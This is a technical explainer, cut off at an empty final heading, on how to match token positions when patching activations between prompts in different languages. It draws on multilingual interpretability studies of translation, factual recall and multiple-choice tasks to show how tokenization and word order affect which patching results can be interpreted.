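# Matching token positions when patching activations between languages

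## Why translated prompts do not line up token by token

Activation patching is used to find out what a neural network's internal states contain and which of them its output depends on. A researcher runs a language model on one prompt, the source prompt, and copies part of its internal state into the model's run on another, the target prompt. If the output changes, the copied state carried information that the model uses. Meng and colleagues introduced the technique in 2022, and researchers have since applied it to multilingual models to learn whether a model does a task the same way in all its languages or separately in each. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024), for instance, examines whether a model uses one internal representation for English "cat" and French "chat" or two.

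If a vector from an English prompt has its usual effect when patched into a Chinese one, that is evidence for a shared mechanism. But the vector comes from a specific token position in the English prompt, and translating the prompt doesn't determine which position in the Chinese version corresponds to it, so the researcher has to choose one.

### Tokens, the residual stream and patching

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, each an entry in a fixed vocabulary. Most tokenizers get their vocabulary by byte pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. GPT-5's tokenizer has 200,019 entries, according to the University of New Mexico's *How LLMs read* (2026). Frequent words become single tokens, while rarer words stay split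 into subwords. GPT-4's older tokenizer, for example, splits French *voudrais* ("would like") into *v*, *oud* and *rais*. The splits depend on frequency, not grammar. The space before a word is usually part of its token, so "cat" at the start of a text and " cat" in the middle of one are usually different vocabulary entries, as *Tokenization*, a chapter of an online course, explains.

The model turns every token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at each position. The running total at a position is its residual stream. Dumas and colleagues write $h_i^{(j)}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $j$, and the update is then

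$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right)$$

where $f_j$ stands for everything that layer $j$ computes. The list in the brackets stops at $i$. Attention, the part of a layer that moves information between positions, can draw on position $i$ and on those before it, and on nothing further right. A vector therefore holds information about its own token and its left context (the tokens before it), never about what follows. At the last position, after the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

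Activation patching interferes with this computation at a chosen point. Take an English source prompt $S$ that asks for the capital of France and a Chinese target prompt $T$ that asks for the capital of Japan. The researcher runs the model on $S$ and stores its vectors, then runs it on $T$ and, after layer $j$, overwrites one vector:

$$h_i^{(j)}(T) := h_{i'}^{(j)}(S)$$

The remaining layers run as usual on the altered state. If the probability of 巴黎 (Paris) rises and that of 东京 (Tokyo) falls, the English vector encoded the country, or perhaps already the capital, in a form the model can use in Chinese. Under the update rule, the change can spread only to the right, so a patch anywhere except the last position affects the answer only if attention in some later layer carries the change forward.

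The equation has one layer index, $j$, and two position indices, $i$ and $i'$. Using the same $j$ on both sides is reasonable because both prompts pass through the same layers. There is no comparable reason to set $i = i'$, since the copy is equally well defined for every pair of positions.

Within one language, researchers can often design prompts so that $i = i'$ is the correct match. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how models process drug names, kept only the 168 sets of prompts in which the drug names had identical token counts and so did the full prompts. Swapping one three-token name for another in a fixed sentence leaves every other token in the same position. When prompts must differ in length, researchers have to specify which positions correspond. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) pairs the section markers of English prompts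 with different time spans and interpolates between them.

Such a correspondence is a position map, a relation that lists the pairs $(i', i)$ of source and target positions between which the researcher copies vectors. The map may be one-to-one. It may also be one-to-many, in which case the researcher writes the source token's vector into all the corresponding target tokens or picks one. If several source tokens correspond to one target token, the equation assigns several values to one vector, and the researcher has to choose among them or combine them. Some tokens have no match in the other prompt, and a target token with no match keeps its own vector.

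### One question in six languages

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, wrote prompts for 30 facts about countries and their capitals, each as an unfinished sentence in six languages. (With them they moved facts from an English model into separately trained models of the other five languages, well above chance.) With X for the country, the prompts run:

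| Language | Prompt | Word for word |
|---|---|---|
| English | The capital of X is | |
| French | La capitale de X est | the capital of X is |
| German | Die Hauptstadt von X ist | the capital of X is |
| Spanish | La capital de X es | the capital of X is |
| Japanese | Xの首都は | X of capital (topic marker) |
| Chinese | X的首都是 | X of capital is |

The four European prompts have the same five slots in the same order, so a researcher could match their words by counting. But the model has only token positions, which depend on how the tokenizer splits each word. The German tokenizer that Zhou and colleagues used splits *Shakespeare* and *Gutenberg* into three subwords each. When a word takes one more token than its translation, every word after it starts one position later, and further splits add to the shift.

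Japanese and Chinese put the country's name before the word for "capital", while English puts it after, so shifting every token index by the same amount cannot align both words. The activations at the country's name also differ in content, because the English name follows "The capital of", while no part of the question precedes the Chinese name.

Some words also have no counterpart in the other language. Japanese and Chinese have no articles, so nothing in those prompts corresponds to "The". The Japanese prompt also has no verb. Its は comes directly before the answer, as "is" does in English, but it marks the topic, and a verb, if the speaker uses one, comes after the answer. Other wordings of the European prompts cause the same problem. German can replace *von Frankreich* with the genitive *Frankreichs*, where a case ending expresses "of" and may or may not be a separate token. In French,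 "the capital of Japan" is *la capitale du Japon*, where *du* combines *de* ("of") with an article that English does not use here.

### One fact, cut into tokens

In the Hugging Face forum thread *How can I get a list of word segmentation results*, a user posted a tokenizer's output for 法国的首都是巴黎 ("The capital of France is Paris"). The code in the thread loads the tokenizer of Qwen3-14B, a multilingual model from Alibaba. The output has five tokens: 法国, 的, 首, 都是, 巴黎. The Chinese for "capital" is 首都 and the verb is 是, but the tokenizer leaves 首 on its own and joins 都 to 是, so no token means "capital" or just "is". The user took this for a grammatical mistake, and the split does not follow dictionary word boundaries. As a reply in the thread explains, 都是 ("are all") is a very frequent string, and the tokenizer's merges can cross word boundaries because Chinese is written without spaces.

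The English sentence comes to six tokens, one for each of its common words. Copying by index number from English into Chinese gives this:

| Index | English vector | Chinese token it overwrites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | 法国 (France) |
| 2 | capital | 的 (of) |
| 3 | of | 首 (first half of "capital") |
| 4 | France | 都是 (second half of "capital", plus "is") |
| 5 | is | 巴黎 (Paris) |
| 6 | Paris | none |

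Copying each English vector to the same index in the Chinese prompt puts none of them at the matching token. In an actual experiment, the prompt stops before the answer. If the tokenizer splits the shortened prompt the same way, index 4 is the last Chinese position, where the model predicts the capital. The vector for "France" goes there. The English vector from which the model was about to predict "Paris" is not copied at all, because the Chinese prompt has no position with its index.

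Matching tokens by meaning works better, but some tokens don't have exactly one partner. "France", "of" and "Paris" each match one Chinese token. "Capital" matches two, 首 and 都是. "Is" also matches 都是, so two English vectors map to one Chinese position, and "The" has no match. The experimenter still has to decide what to write into 都是, because a dictionary doesn't determine that.

Translated prompts can fail to line up even when they have the same number of tokens. According to the counts in *Tokenization*, Qwen3.5's tokenizer splits "The cat sat on the mat" into six tokens in English, four in Chinese, nine in Spanish and six in Japanese. The English and Japanese versions would pass a filter for identical length, but the Japanese sentence, 猫がマットの上に座った, ends with its verb, while the English one ends with "mat".

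### How far the counts diverge

The University of New Mexico page lists token counts for a request for a train ticket to Tokyo. GPT-5's tokenizer splits the request into 13 tokens in English and Spanish, 15 in French, 12 in Chinese and 17 in Japanese. GPT-4's also produces 13 in English, but 19 in French and 28 in Japanese. A position map is therefore specific to both the pair of prompts and the tokenizer, and a researcher who repeats an experiment on a model with a different tokenizer has to make a new one.

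In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) counted tokens in 1,997 English news sentences and their professional translations, using tokenizers of widely used 2026 models. Depending on the tokenizer, French needs 31% to 58% more tokens than English for the same content, German 29% to 56% more, and Spanish 23% to 46% more, while Chinese ranges from 5% fewer to 40% more. The median language among 124 translations needs 1.69 to 2.15 times the English count. The ratio is much higher for languages that a tokenizer's vocabulary covers badly. Hindi takes 1.34 times as many tokens as English with Google's Gemma 3 but 4.56 times as many with Qwen3, and Khmer takes 14.32 times as many with Mistral's Tekken. *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports a median ratio of 1.88 for African languages on GPT-5's tokenizer, with Hausa at 1.35 and N'Ko at 8.92.

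Translated prompts may not line up token by token even when the two languages need about the same number of tokens overall. Qwen3's tokenizer uses only 3% more tokens for Chinese text than for English, yet a tokenizer from the same family merged "capital" and "is" into a single token.

Researchers who patch activations usually want the vector of one particular word, so the number of tokens in each word matters more than the length of whole texts. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) counted tokens for lists of words in several languages. With the tokenizer of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, English words averaged 1.39 tokens, Chinese words 1.80, French words 2.03 and German words 2.12. About three quarters of the English words were a single token, compared with only about a quarter of the German ones. A researcher working in English can therefore often use the only token for a concept, while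 one working in German more often has to choose among several. The gap is smaller with newer vocabularies, but it remains. *Tokka-Bench* (2026) reports 1.3 tokens per word for English, 1.5 for French and 1.7 for German with the tokenizer of OpenAI's gpt-oss.

### When the vector goes to the wrong place

If a patch from English into Chinese changes nothing, the model may handle the two languages by separate mechanisms, or the vector may have landed where no later layer uses that kind of information, as when the vector for "capital" overwrites the one for 的. The measured result is the same in both cases. Zhou and colleagues first tried a patch at the last token and a single layer, and it barely changed the answer even when source and target were in the same language, so separate mechanisms for different languages can't explain that failure.

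Such errors are more likely in languages whose words split into more pieces and whose word order is further from English. These are often the languages one might already expect to share the least with English, so a researcher who ranks languages by patching success could end up ranking them by tokenization instead. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports a similar pattern without patching. It compares an internal direction linked to a model's assistant persona across languages, averaging vectors over tokens. The more tokens per character a language requires, the less its direction resembles the English one (a correlation of −0.875). The association weakens but persists after controlling for how much web text exists in each language. Tokenization may account for part of the apparent distance, but how much can't be determined from a correlation alone.

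A patch that seems to succeed can also mislead. Suppose $i$ and $i'$ are the last positions of the two prompts and $j$ is the last layer. The English vector there already contains the result of the English run's computation, and the model computes its next-token probabilities from that vector alone. The patched Chinese run therefore produces exactly the output of the English run, whatever the prompts are about and whether or not the languages share anything. A vector patched into the wrong position can also destroy the target's own information, which lowers the probability of Tokyo without raising that of Paris. A researcher who records only the drop will count it as transfer.

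## Patching only the last token of the prompt

Last-token patching replaces the vector at the last token of the target prompt with the one from the last token of the source prompt, and leaves the vectors at all other target tokens unchanged. A left-to-right model predicts the next word at the last token, so if each prompt stops just before the answer, this position has the same role in English, Chinese and Turkish, regardless of the number or order of the tokens before it.

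For the prompts about France, this copies the vector at "is" to 都是, the last Chinese token before the answer. The tokenizer has joined half of the Chinese word for "capital" to the verb, but this does no harm here. Left context also causes less trouble, because the model has processed the whole question by the end of either prompt.

Some researchers go further and give all their prompts the same ending. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, put questions in five languages into a format that ends in "Answer:" and patch at the colon. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, end their translation prompts with the name of the output language and a colon. They argue that the fixed final token gives the copy a positional meaning. Prompts such as "The capital of X is" and Xの首都は meet only the weaker condition that the answer comes next, since they end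 in different words.

### The procedure, layer by layer

Let the source prompt have $n_S$ tokens and the target prompt $n_T$. The patch at layer $j$ is then

$$h_{n_T}^{(j)}(T) := h_{n_S}^{(j)}(S)$$

and a full experiment tries every $j$ in turn:

1. Choose pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly. (In a study of errors, choose a source that it gets right and a target that it gets wrong.) Check that the possible answers start with different tokens, since the model's next-token probabilities can't otherwise tell them apart.
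2. Run the source prompt once and store the last token's vector after each layer.
3. For each layer $j$, run the target prompt, overwrite its last vector after that layer, and let the remaining layers finish.
4. Record the probability of each possible answer, average over all pairs, and plot the averages against $j$.

For a model with 32 layers, that makes one source run and 32 patched runs per pair.

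The curves can be interpreted because layers after $j$ can still attend from the last position to the earlier target tokens, which the patch does not change. The final answer therefore combines what the source vector already contained at layer $j$ with what later layers retrieve from the target prompt. If the two prompts differ in several respects, such as the output language and the word to translate, the researcher can see at which layer the answer starts to follow the source prompt in each respect.

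### One word to translate, two output languages

Dumas and colleagues began with an experiment of this kind on Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer, mostly English model from Meta. Each prompt contains five examples of single-word translations and ends at the opening quotation mark where the sixth translation belongs. Source prompts translate from German into Italian, target prompts translate from French into Chinese, and the words to be translated in each pair stand for different concepts. The 200 pairs covered 41 source concepts and 38 target concepts. For every concept and language, the researchers added up the probabilities of the first tokens of all the translations listed in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary.

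Suppose the source asks for "book" and the target for "lemon". Four answers are then possible:

| Answer | Word taken from | Output language taken from | Layers where it dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 柠檬 (lemon, Chinese) | target | target | 0–11 |
| *limone* (lemon, Italian) | target | source | about 12–16 |
| *libro* (book, Italian) | source | source | about 17–31 |
| 书 (book, Chinese) | source | target | none |

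From layer 12, the last token's vector determines the output language, and from about layer 16 it also determines the word. *Limone* is the most informative answer because neither prompt would produce it without the patch. The vector contains something equivalent to "write Italian", which works on a French word even though the vector comes from a prompt that translates German. *Libro* is much weaker evidence because the source run would have produced it anyway.

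The output language reaches the last position before the concept does, so by the time the vector there contains "book" it also contains "Italian", and the patch moves both. The absence of 书 therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a concept of a book separate from the Italian or German word for one. At this point, Dumas and colleagues still considered it possible either that the model represents concept and language independently or that it entangles them. To decide between these hypotheses, they had to patch at the word to be translated instead.

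Dumas and colleagues also tested what the last token's vector contains before layer 12. They took source prompts in the usual format but filled them with random words in random languages, so that no correct translation existed. Up to layer 11, patching from these prompts did not reduce how often the model produced the right Chinese word, so the vector at that depth evidently contains nothing about the particular translation. It does contain other information, since changing the format of the source prompt reduced accuracy. When the source was only a label and a quotation mark, without examples, accuracy began to fall at layer 4. When the source had the sign @ in place of quotation marks, accuracy fell in the first few layers but hardly at all from layer 5 to layer 11. The researchers suggest that the vector first encodes the punctuation mark itself and later a general signal that the answer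 goes here.

This matters for prompts that end in ordinary words. If patching from "is" to は in the first layers lowers accuracy, the cause may simply be that the two final tokens differ, as with the @ sign. A researcher who takes the drop as evidence of language-specific processing will underestimate how much processing the languages share.

In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, the stretch of layers where the patch produces *limone* is less pronounced. The language and the word seem to arrive at layers closer together in these models, so the patch can separate them at fewer layers.

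### Facts, with English as the source

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, used last-token patching on facts such as capitals and official languages. Each fact has a subject (France), a relation (capital of) and an object, which is the answer (Paris). Two of their models, XGLM with 7.5 billion parameters and EuroLLM with 9 billion, read left to right. The third, mT5, has an encoder that reads a whole sentence with a gap in it and a decoder that writes the missing words, and the patch goes to the decoder's last token. The source prompt is always in English. The experimenters kept only facts that the model completes correctly, and paired them in three ways:

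| What the prompts share | English source | Target | Telling answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | The capital of France is | The language spoken in Germany is | "Berlin": the relation has moved, the object has not |
| Relation | France's capital is | La capital de Alemania es (Germany's capital is) | English "Berlin": the language has moved, the object has not. *París*: the reverse |
| Subject | France's capital is | El idioma oficial de Francia es (France's official language is) | *París*: the relation has moved, the language has not. English "French": the reverse |

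Pairs in one language showed a stretch of layers at which the answer was "Berlin". There the last vector encodes "capital of" without yet encoding "Paris", and later layers apply the relation to the country in the target prompt. For pairs in two languages, the results with Russian targets were:

| Model | Same relation: target's answer, in English | Same relation: source's answer, in Russian | Same subject: source's answer, in Russian | Same subject: target's answer, in English |
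|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM | 51.4% | 2.2% | 64.8% | 4.1% |
| EuroLLM | 63.5% | 4.6% | 61.7% | 9.3% |
| mT5 | 36.1% | 1.1% | 6.3% | 8.9% |

Both kinds of pair are necessary for the argument. When the subject is the same, *París* has two possible explanations. The vector may carry the relation "capital of", which later layers apply to *Francia*, or it may already carry a language-independent concept of Paris, which later layers put into Spanish. The pairs with the same relation and different countries are evidence against the second explanation. If the vector carried a language-independent concept of Paris, the model would output *París* for these pairs too, instead of Germany's capital, but such answers are rare (at most 8.7% for any language and model).

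In XGLM and EuroLLM, the relation therefore reaches the last position first, followed by the output language and then the object. An exception is EuroLLM with Vietnamese targets, a language absent from its training data. When the subject was shared, it gave the source's answer in Vietnamese in only 3.9% of cases and the target's answer in English in 8.0%. In mT5, the relation and the language arrive at about the same layers, so the patch can't separate them. Fierro and colleagues attribute this to mT5's architecture, in which the decoder has access to the encoder's finished output at every layer and doesn't need to gather the information in stages.

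A request built from English words works on a country name in Russian or Korean, so the model must represent the subject in a form that suits both languages. When the relation was the same, patching the middle layers of XGLM and EuroLLM hardly lowered the probability of the correct answer in the target language, and raised it for some languages. In those languages, the English version of "capital of" worked better than the one the model had built from the target prompt. I find these results hard to reconcile with wholly separate mechanisms for each language.

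### Which arrives first, the task or the language?

Dumas and colleagues describe the order in Fierro's experiments as the opposite of their own, since their model determines the output language first and Fierro's models determine it after the relation. Fierro and colleagues explain the difference by treating the last token's vector as a function vector, which makes the model carry out a particular task on whatever the context supplies. In a translation prompt, the task is "translate into Italian", which includes the output language. In a question about a capital, the task is "find the capital", and the model specifies the language later.

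On this account, the two studies' results largely agree. Dumas's translation prompts all set the same kind of task, so the experiment compares only the output language and the answer, and can't show when the relation reaches the last position. Both studies find that the output language reaches that position before the answer does.

Later work splits translation into more stages. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) patches between prompts whose output languages differ in word order. One prompt asks for "green car" in French, where the noun comes first, and the other asks for "red chair" in Dutch, where the adjective comes first. In Llama 3 8B, patching from the Dutch prompt into the French one changes the output from *voiture* (car) to *verte* (green, still French) at layer 14, to Dutch *groene* (green) at layer 17, and to *rode* (red) at layer 19. Word order, language and content changed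 in this sequence in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. However, the effects that suggest a separate stage for word order are small. On average, patching raised the probability of answers like *verte* by at most 0.10, and by 0.02 or less in the smallest model.

Qian and Scherrer found that whether the output's language or its content changes first depends on the target language. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, patching switches the output to English at about layer 16 and changes the content of the sentence at layer 17. Switches to most other languages happen only at layers 22 to 24, after the content changes. They are also much less reliable. At best, patching changed 44% of outputs from Khmer to Chinese and 12% from Swedish to Nynorsk or the reverse. Dumas's source prompts asked for Italian, and a different language might have moved the boundary at layer 12.

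### Multiple-choice questions

Longer tasks rarely have a one-word answer that directly follows the prompt in every language. Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (*Can you map it to English?*, 2025) solved this by turning reading and reasoning tasks into multiple-choice questions. The model answers with a Latin letter whatever the language of the question, so the prompts end the same way and the output language doesn't affect the comparison.

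The experimenters tested whether an English vector can repair a mistake in another language. On Belebele, a reading test with 900 questions per language and four options each, Llama 3.1 8B answered 723 questions correctly in English and 624 in Italian. It answered 148 questions correctly in English but wrongly in Italian. For these, the experimenters copied the English vector into the Italian run, either at the last token or at the one before it, and counted how often the answer changed to the correct letter.

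Patching the last token flips few answers before layer 16. The share of flipped answers then rises sharply and keeps rising, to almost 100% in the final layer. When the penultimate token is patched instead, the share jumps at layer 14 and falls steeply in the layers after 25. A patch there affects the answer only if later attention carries it to the last position, and by layer 25 attention has already moved most of the relevant information. A patch at the last token is already in that position, so it can still change the answer in the final layer.

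Ravisankar and colleagues call the success in the final layer trivial because a patch there replaces the output, as it would for any two prompts. Patching earlier can cause a milder form of the same problem, since a vector can contain the decision "B" several layers before the end. In one Hindi item, about a medical student who fails a test by one point, the answer flips only when the patch is applied at layer 30. They attribute the flip to a signal about the next token, rather than to the meaning of the story.

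To measure how much of the effect comes from the answer letter alone, they ran a control patch with a vector from an unrelated English question that has the same correct letter. At layer 14 of the penultimate token, the matching English vector flipped 102 of the 148 Italian failures (68.9%). For 61 questions (41.2% of the 148), only the matching vector worked. The control vector also flipped the other 41, so without the control, two fifths of the flips would have been wrongly counted as transfer between languages.

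The 61 remaining cases also need some care, because an unrelated vector not only lacks the right content but also brings in wrong content, which may keep an answer from flipping. In translations where the output language stayed the same, Qian and Scherrer found that patching in a vector from the matching sentence at layer 17 raised the quality score by 1.79 points, while a vector from another sentence lowered it by 2.35. The gap between a matching and an unrelated patch therefore includes damage done by the unrelated one.

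### Too close to the output, and too much in one vector

Because late patches succeed for any pair of prompts, similar curves for different languages are weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Kim and colleagues patched two models in the 70-billion-parameter class at the final colon, separately for attention and for the MLP blocks, the parts of a layer that process each position on its own. For the MLP blocks, the curves were nearly identical in all 20 directions between the five languages. The effect was almost zero in early layers, climbed steeply after about layer 60 and spiked at the end. They consider this consistent with MLP blocks storing facts independently of language. But patches closer to the output tend to change it more in any language, which would produce much the same shape. Their measure, the distance between the next-token probabilities before and after the patch, also includes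 changes that don't move the output towards the source's answer.

Mixed answers such as *limone* avoid the problem because later layers must combine information from both prompts to produce them. A researcher who reports only how often the source's answer appears will overestimate sharing in the late layers.

The vector also carries the task, the output language and the answer, so a rise in performance isn't enough to tell which of them helped. Qian and Scherrer took sentences that Gemma translates well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the last token's vector from the good run into the bad one. When the good run translated into English, the patch raised the score against the English reference translation by 8.0 points at layer 15 and by 28.5 at layer 16. A vector from a different sentence raised it by 7.8 and 28.5 points at the same layers. The patch therefore transferred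 the instruction to write English, but the scores give no evidence that it transferred anything about the sentence.

One layer later, the patch does transfer content. On Belebele questions that the model had got wrong in one language and right in another, the matching vector raised accuracy from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while a vector from another question stayed at about 26%, close to chance. Without the unrelated vector for comparison, the patch would have appeared to work at both layers, and a mere switch to English could have been mistaken for shared content.

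### What happens at the earlier words

The last position receives the results of computation at other positions, so a patch there can't show how the model produced those results. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), the English prompts have the form "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", and the model has to supply "linguist". Patching the subject, "linguist", works in early layers, and patching the final token works in late layers, so a last-token experiment on the same prompts would miss what happens at "linguist".

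Fierro and colleagues found early activity of this kind with another method, adding noise to the subject's tokens and then restoring single vectors to see which brought the answer back. The subject's last token had a strong effect in both EuroLLM and mT5, and in EuroLLM the effect already appeared in the earlier layers. Their patches at the prompt's last token test these vectors only indirectly, by showing that an English relation can operate on a foreign subject. Those patches don't show whether the model reaches the subject's common form by the same steps in each language.

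A failed patch in early layers is not evidence of separate mechanisms, because the information may not have reached the last token yet. A failure in later layers is also inconclusive. Qian and Scherrer could almost never switch the output between Swedish and Nynorsk, although the last-token vectors for the two languages differ consistently. They warn against concluding that a signal is absent, because other positions, or several layers together, may carry it.

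### Languages that do not put the answer last

Last-token patching requires a prompt that ends where the answer begins, and such prompts are hard to write in some languages. Japanese usually puts the verb at the end, so in XはYで生まれた ("X was born in Y"), "was born" comes after the place. Cutting the sentence before Y leaves only Xは ("as for X"), which doesn't indicate that the answer should be a birthplace. A researcher can rephrase the prompt as "X's birthplace is", but a ready-made set of templates may not include that version.

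Fierro and colleagues took their sentences from such a set. For XGLM and EuroLLM they could use only templates with the answer at the end. For mT5, which fills gaps anywhere in a sentence, they could use all of them. The number of facts that each model completed correctly, and that were therefore available for patching, was:

| Language | XGLM | EuroLLM | mT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,812 | 2,332 | 1,543 |
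| Turkish | 418 | 799 | 1,058 |
| Korean | 116 | 308 | 630 |
| Japanese | 6 | 42 | 358 |

In English the left-to-right models have more usable facts than mT5. In the three verb-final languages they have fewer, and in Japanese almost none.

The template rule explains only part of this. It left XGLM with 1,790 Japanese facts to test, even though the experimenters had relaxed another filter to keep more of them, while mT5 had 4,124, or 2.3 times as many. The larger part of the difference is in accuracy. XGLM completed 0.3% of its Japanese facts correctly and mT5 8.7%. Some of that may also come from the templates, because a fact counted as known if any available wording produced the right answer, so fewer wordings gave XGLM fewer chances. But mT5 also receives the words after the blank, including the verb, and the models differ in size and training data. The Hebrew results show how much training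 alone can matter. The rule removed none of XGLM's Hebrew facts (4,403 remained), yet XGLM, which had no Hebrew in its training data, got 13 right, and mT5 got 565.

The Japanese results are fragile because XGLM's 134 English–Japanese pairs with a shared relation must reuse the same six Japanese facts. Six facts are too few to show that Japanese shares less with English than Russian does, even though only 3.0% of the Japanese pairs gave the target's answer in English, against 51.4% of the Russian pairs. Fierro and colleagues left Japanese out of their main analysis of both left-to-right models.

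A question format can recover many of the lost prompts. Kim and colleagues put the answer after "Answer:", so the Japanese or Korean question can end with whatever word its grammar requires. After keeping only the questions where Llama 3.1 70B knew the individual facts and wasn't guessing from shortcuts, they still had 6,982 in Japanese and 7,106 in Korean, compared with 10,059 in English. Their model is far larger than XGLM, and they kept the names of people and other starting entities in English spelling, so the format isn't the only reason so many questions remained.

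Using only unfinished sentences as prompts can also exaggerate how much processing the languages share. This keeps only the Japanese prompts that put the relation before the answer, as English does, and that the model can complete correctly. If the model handles verb-final sentences differently, the difference is least likely to show up in these prompts.

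## Patching at the last piece of the key word

Patching at the last token never made Dumas's model answer 书, the word for the source concept in the target's output language, because the output language reaches the last token before the concept does. To move a concept without its language, a researcher can patch earlier in the prompt, at the word that expresses the concept. If the tokenizer splits that word, researchers usually patch at its last subword, called the concept position. In the prompts about capitals, the vector at "France" then replaces the one at 日本 (Japan), regardless of where each word appears in its sentence.

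### Where a split word comes together

Patching uses the last subword because each token's vector can reflect only that token and the ones before it. If a tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into *un*, *h* and *appiness*, the vectors at *un* and *h* can't reflect the rest of the word. *Appiness* is the first position whose vector can reflect the whole word. Vectors at later positions can too, but they also contain information about other words.

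A model can access the whole word at its last subword, but it may not assemble the word there. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Llama 2 7B with English words and with nonwords made by shuffling subwords. A simple classifier told words from nonwords with 89% accuracy from the last subword's vector at layer 13, but with only 61% accuracy from the second-to-last subword's vector. The researchers also inserted the last subword's vector into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the whole original word in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the split words, no layer's vector worked. The repetition prompt may fail on some vectors that the model could use in other ways, but a researcher can't assume that every split word has a usable vector at its end, even in English.

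Models need more layers to assemble words that are split into more pieces. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, split common English words artificially and patched between them in the same model. Attention in the second layer carries a signal from the earlier pieces to the last one, where the MLP block combines it with that piece's own vector. For words in two pieces, copying the last piece's vector after layer 2 moved the model 80% of the way towards the copied word. For words in six pieces, the same shift took until layer 6. Models with an older way of encoding token positions needed 5 to 10 layers.

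A patch at one early layer could therefore copy a complete representation of the English word but only a partial one of the German word. If the German vector then has less effect, the cause may be that the German word is split into more pieces, not that the languages use different mechanisms.

Later layers also seem to use this position. *Pommes de terre* has more tokens than its translation, "potatoes", so a model can't translate it token by token. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) identifies attention heads that copy meanings in such cases, and they attend to the ends of multi-token words.

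### Finding the position and patching upwards

Dumas and colleagues cut the source prompt off after the key word, so that the word's last subword is the last token. This doesn't change the vector, because later tokens can't affect it. The target prompt has to continue to its end, so the researcher needs the word's index. Zhou and colleagues look for a marker word and take the token just before it. In "The capital of France is", the marker can be "is". In the Chinese prompt, 是 ("is") follows the word for "capital" rather than the country, so the marker has to be 的. In the Japanese prompt, it has to be の. A more general method is to use the tokenizer's mapping from tokens to characters and take the token that contains the word's last character. This always returns a token, but the token may include characters from outside the word. For 首都 ("capital") in the Qwen example, it returns 都是, which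 also contains the verb.

Having found the two concept positions, $\rho_S$ in the source and $\rho_T$ in the target, researchers usually patch every layer from a starting layer $j$ to the top layer $L$:

$$h_{\rho_T}^{(k)}(T) := h_{\rho_S}^{(k)}(S) \qquad \text{for } k = j, j+1, \ldots, L$$

If only one layer were patched, the layers above it would keep updating the vector with information from the target prompt, including any earlier subwords of its key word. Dumas and colleagues also saw the concept reach the last token over several layers, roughly 16 to 20. When a range of layers is patched, attention reads the source's vector at every layer in that range.

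The resulting curves mean something different from single-layer curves. Success with $j = 0$ doesn't show that the vector at layer 0 contains the concept, since the patch also supplies the vectors at all higher layers. The layer at which success ends is more informative, because when the patch starts after it, later positions have already received the information they use from the target's word. The trivial success that makes late last-token patches uninformative can't occur here, because no layer uses the top layer's output at an earlier position.

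### One source word, then the mean of five

Dumas and colleagues first kept the languages of their last-token experiment but copied the vectors from German *Buch* ("book") to the last subword of the French word for "lemon". For starting layers 0 to 15, the model gave a high probability to 书 ("book"), which last-token patching had never produced. From layer 16 on, it returned to 柠檬 ("lemon"). The examples in the source prompt all have Italian translations, yet the answer is Chinese, so the patch moved the concept without changing the output language.

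Patching at this position can't reveal every difference between prompts. Qian and Scherrer patched the source sentence in pairs of translation prompts that share that sentence, and the probability of the reference translation didn't change. If two prompts differ only in a language name that comes after the sentence, their vectors at the sentence are identical, so the patch changes nothing.

The answer 书 fits both hypotheses that Dumas and colleagues had left open. If concept and language are independent, the vector at *Buch* contains a general concept of a book, and the model expresses it using one procedure for each output language. If they are entangled, the vector contains something like "German *Buch*", and the model has a separate procedure for every pair of languages, here German to Chinese.

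To separate the hypotheses, the researchers replaced the single source vector with an average. They wrote five source prompts, $S_1$ to $S_5$, about the same concept. The word to translate was in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish or Russian, and the output languages were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. The target prompt still translated from French into Chinese:

$$h_{\rho_T}^{(k)}(T) := \frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5} h_{\rho_m}^{(k)}(S_m) \qquad \text{for } k = j, \ldots, L$$

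Suppose each vector is the sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_{\ell_m}$. The mean is then

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_m}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5} z_{\ell_m}$$

The concept part keeps its full strength, while the language parts blend. If concept and language are entangled, the vectors have no common part to preserve. Dumas and colleagues expected that, in that case, the mixture would interfere with the procedures for particular language pairs and lower the probability of 书.

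The probability rose instead, again for starting layers 0 to 15. Averaging also helped in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B. The researchers conclude that all of these models use language-independent concept representations.

The result is good evidence against strict entanglement, but the argument has two gaps. First, the mean still contains each language's vector at a fifth of its strength, so the argument holds only if no language-specific procedure could work with so weak an input. Second, one of the five source words is in Chinese, the language of the required answer, so for "book", part of the average comes from 书 itself. The patch from German alone shows that transfer doesn't depend on this overlap, but some of the improvement might depend on it.

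### What the averaging removes

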